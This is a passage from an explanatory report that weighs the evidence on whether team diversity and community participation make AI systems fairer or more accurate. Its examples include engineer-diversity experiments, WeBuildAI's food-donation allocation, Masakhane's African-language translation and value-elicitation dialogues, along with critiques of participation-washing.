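Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, minority engineers, or engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious associations between gender and careers. However, engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors. For example, two men's models were more likely to be wrong about the same people than a man's and a woman's.

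This matters if a company averages several models. Suppose each of two models has an average squared error of 100 and doesn't guess too high or too low overall. If r is the correlation between their errors, the average of their predictions has a squared error of 100 × (1 + r) / 2. That is 90 if r is 0.8, but 50 if the errors are uncorrelated. A mixed pair can therefore be more accurate even though neither model is less biased than the other. But averaging does not remove a fault that both models share. If the training data lead both to underrate women by ten points, their average will do the same.

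The finding is easy to misread. VentureBeat had to correct the headline and text of its report, though the web address still contains the claim that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias. The corrected report says that, individually, everyone was more or less equally biased.

The evidence is also weaker for some groups of engineers than for others. About 29% were women, or well over 100 people, but only about 5% were Black or Latino, or roughly 20 people. With about five of them in each condition, the study cannot rule out a sizeable difference. The researchers could randomly assign data but not gender, so the women who joined the bootcamp may have differed from the men in other ways.

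Fazelpour and De-Arteaga raise a more basic objection. The engineers worked alone, so they could not benefit from discussion. The researchers had already chosen what to predict and how to measure success. They had also disguised the names of the input variables, so an engineer who knew from experience that one of them was misleading for women might not have recognised it. The experiment therefore did not test the choices where a designer's background is supposed to matter most.

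Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept that many real engineers work to a fixed specification. The result is informative for jobs like these. A company that hires more women to carry out the same specification on the same data has little reason to expect each of them to produce less biased predictions.

### Choosing features in pairs

A later experiment did let people work together and choose what a system should do. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, asked each of 27 pairs of software engineering students to rate 24 proposed features of a bank's planned AI system for approving loans, from 1 (do not build) to 4 (high priority). Three reviewers had already agreed that eight features would promote fairness, eight would put it at risk and eight were neutral. One feature would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

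The researchers paired the students at random and asked about their backgrounds afterwards. They compared the 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ person with the other 14.

| Average per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features rejected or risky ones given top priority (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

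Pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected about one more risky feature than the other pairs, but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones. They mentioned inclusion more often in their written reasons, while the other pairs focused more on business goals. The title claims more than these results support. Magalhães and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was too small, and they chose to compare the pairs by sexual orientation only after seeing that it divided them into two groups of similar size. Nobody built the loan system, so the experiment cannot show whether the pairs' choices would have changed its errors.

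### Food donations: people who train their own voters

Other projects involve the people a system affects. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, an American charity, take surplus food from donors to organisations that can use it. Someone must choose which organisation receives each donation, and the closest may not be the one in greatest need.

In the WeBuildAI project (2019), Min Kyung Lee and co-authors asked people involved in the donation service to design its allocation rule. They collected judgments from 23 people: three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers. They used these judgments to build a model of each person's views, then had the models vote on where each donation should go.

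IFOW, a British research institute on the future of work, reports that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved procedural fairness, meaning the fairness of how decisions are made. Both results are worthwhile, but a person can feel well represented by a model that would often choose differently from them. The recipients were organisations, so the people who eat the food took part only indirectly, if at all.

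### Masakhane: speakers who check the translations

Masakhane is an online research community founded in 2019 to build machine translation for African languages. In 2018, 5 of the 2,695 institutional affiliations at five major language-technology conferences were African. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues report in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) that the community grew to more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries within about a year. It required no qualifications and offered tutorials that ran on free online computers. Members could collect text, translate, train models or check the results, and many moved between roles.

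The participants chose languages that mattered to them and published 46 translation models, most of them from English into African languages, with test scores. They also found new sources of text. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped open up public records that had been hard to access.

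Most of the models were trained on religious texts translated for missionary work, and their test sentences came from the same collection. Eleven volunteer speakers therefore corrected the models' translations of other material. The table uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases two texts share. The first column compares the model's output with existing translations, and the other two compare it with the speakers' corrected versions.

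| Language | Religious text | COVID-19 survey | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Hausa | 41.1 | 27.0 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Swahili | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

The Dendi model looked almost as good as the Pidgin one on religious text, but it was useless for the survey, where its corrector had to make more changes than there were words. Speakers start from the model's wording when they correct a translation, which should raise the score, so such low scores are particularly bad. The same effect may partly explain why Yoruba and Swahili scored higher against corrected translations than on religious text.

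Here participation exposed errors that the standard test had missed. Nobody built comparable models without the speakers, so the work does not show that participation reduces errors. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) notes that research on Swahili and Hausa grew steeply after 2018, around the time Masakhane began. The timing suggests that Masakhane contributed to this growth, but interest in these languages may have been rising anyway.

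### A dialogue about what a person values

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) tested whether a structured conversation helps a model learn one person's values. The system shows a user varied examples of an AI's behaviour and asks for a short explanation of what is right or wrong with each. A language model then guesses which features the user cares about and suggests others to consider. After the user responds, the system asks about the cases where its predictions are least certain. It uses the whole conversation to predict the user's other judgments.

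In one study, nine people from the researchers' university judged dilemmas from the Moral Machine. The system predicted an average of 65% of each person's judgments, compared with 53% for a simpler version that used only the explanations from the first step. Each person had 20 test dilemmas, so the gain is between two and three more correct predictions per person. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 4 to 27 percentage points, and the p-value was 0.05, so the evidence is borderline. The full system also had more information than the simpler version, so the benefit may not come from reflection itself.

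Ordinary training on labelled examples did better than the dialogue on these dilemmas. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own answers reached 79%, and one trained on everyone's pooled answers reached 77%. The dialogue did better in a second study, in which 21 people judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. It reached 68%, compared with 59% for a network trained on one person's answers and 48% for the pooled network, which was no better than guessing.

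People agreed less about respect than about the crashes. They mentioned 12 features, such as whether the worker picked up its neighbours' rubbish. One person cared only about whether it stayed on its own land, while three others considered seven features each. The pooled network was trained on 630 answers, with equal contributions from every participant, but it did not learn what any of them meant by respect. When people use the same word differently, a conversation averaging about 16 minutes can therefore teach a model more than hundreds of pooled ratings. But Blair and colleagues tested each model only on the person who had taught it, so their results do not cover people who took no part.

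### Results that few projects measure

To test whether involving a group in design makes a system work better for it, researchers could give two teams the same data and budget, include members of the group in only one team, and compare the finished systems on new people from the group. None of the projects above did this. Cowgill and colleagues came closest, since they measured bias against women on new people, but they randomly varied the data, advice and incentives rather than who took part.

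*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects. It records who took part, how and at what stage, but not how well the resulting systems worked. Participants most often helped to define the problem (85 projects), govern the system (72) or evaluate it (57). They less often helped to train the model (16) or develop it (9). Half of the projects were in North America or Europe, partly because the searches relied mainly on sources in English and German.

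*Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that frontline users can improve a system's performance and reveal risks that developers miss, but adds that most participatory efforts remain limited in scope. *The Right to AI* (2025) still treats comparing participatory with non-participatory systems as a possibility for future research, and suggests measuring transparency, fairness and trust. Measuring trust cannot replace measuring error, because people may trust a system more when they helped to design it, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes about them.

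### Consultation without power, and unpaid work

Critics also doubt that participation gives people much influence. Mona Sloane and co-authors use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that benefit the designers at the participants' expense and make decisions look more democratic than they were. For example, a company might hold workshops about a benefits system after deciding to automate the payments. *The Right to AI* warns that people who are consulted repeatedly without any visible result may stop taking part.

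Participants in design can have real authority. Masakhane's members vote on the agendas of their meetings and choose which languages to work on. In Mushkani's catalogue, communities led 39 of the projects, and only 6 were public consultations. But Mushkani included a project only if documents described a way for people to influence decisions, so the catalogue cannot show how often consultation gives people no influence.

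A related criticism is that developers benefit from unpaid work. Masakhane's evaluators were volunteers, and some asked family or friends for help, but they gained models for their own languages, and more than ten participants went on to publish research. The exchange is less balanced when a company asks a marginalised community to find faults in a commercial chatbot. *Provocation* (2024) asks how such communities would benefit from the improved model, but still supports involving them. Paying participants would help, as would giving communities control over how others may use their data, which some projects on Indigenous languages do.

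### A few people speaking for many

Twenty-three people designed the food-donation rule, and nine students or staff from one university judged the crashes. In Masakhane's tests, the person who corrected the Igbo translations had to choose one of the language's many dialects, so the score partly reflects that choice. Organisers also decide whom to approach. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) examined recruitment in 37 participatory projects and argues that it can affect whether a project meets its goals.

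How much the small numbers matter depends on what the participants are doing. One Dendi speaker is enough to discover that a translation is gibberish, and others can check the finding. But one speaker cannot settle which dialect a national health service should use, because that is a choice between people's interests. For such choices, organisers need a defensible way to select participants and combine their conflicting votes.

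Proportional representation may not be the right aim either. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest that a panel discussing algorithms that predict reoffending in the United States give Black, Latino and Indigenous communities a larger share of seats than their share of the population, because the justice system has disproportionately harmed them. Such a panel is deliberately unrepresentative of the population, so its majority vote should not be reported as the public's opinion.

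Asking more people also does little good if the options are poor. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can hinder a fairer distribution. If 300 families want the 100 places at a district's only good school, an algorithm can take every family's ranking into account and still disappoint 200 of them. Those families might prefer to discuss why the other schools are worse, but they can't say so on a ranking form.

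### Local participation and general models

Most successful examples of participation involve one charity, one language or one task, but companies now build general models for use almost everywhere. Harini Suresh and co-authors argued in 2024 that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for every purpose, because nobody can foresee all its uses. A nurse can explain what a hospital's triage system must not miss, but would struggle much more to say how a general language model should behave in schools, banks and courts.

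In *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), Moats and Ganguly examine ten projects from OpenAI's programme on democratic input to AI. They question the assumptions that participation must work at a large scale, concern a single model and produce abstract principles that people agree on. A principle such as "be respectful" could win wide support while hiding the disagreements that Blair and colleagues found among just 21 people.

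Suresh and co-authors propose more participation at two levels closer to use than the general model. People in a field such as healthcare would develop shared tools, rules and tests, and the communities affected by each application would help decide how it uses the model. A clinic's patients could then insist on a test in their own language and reject a model that failed it. They would still depend on the company that trained the model to change its original data.
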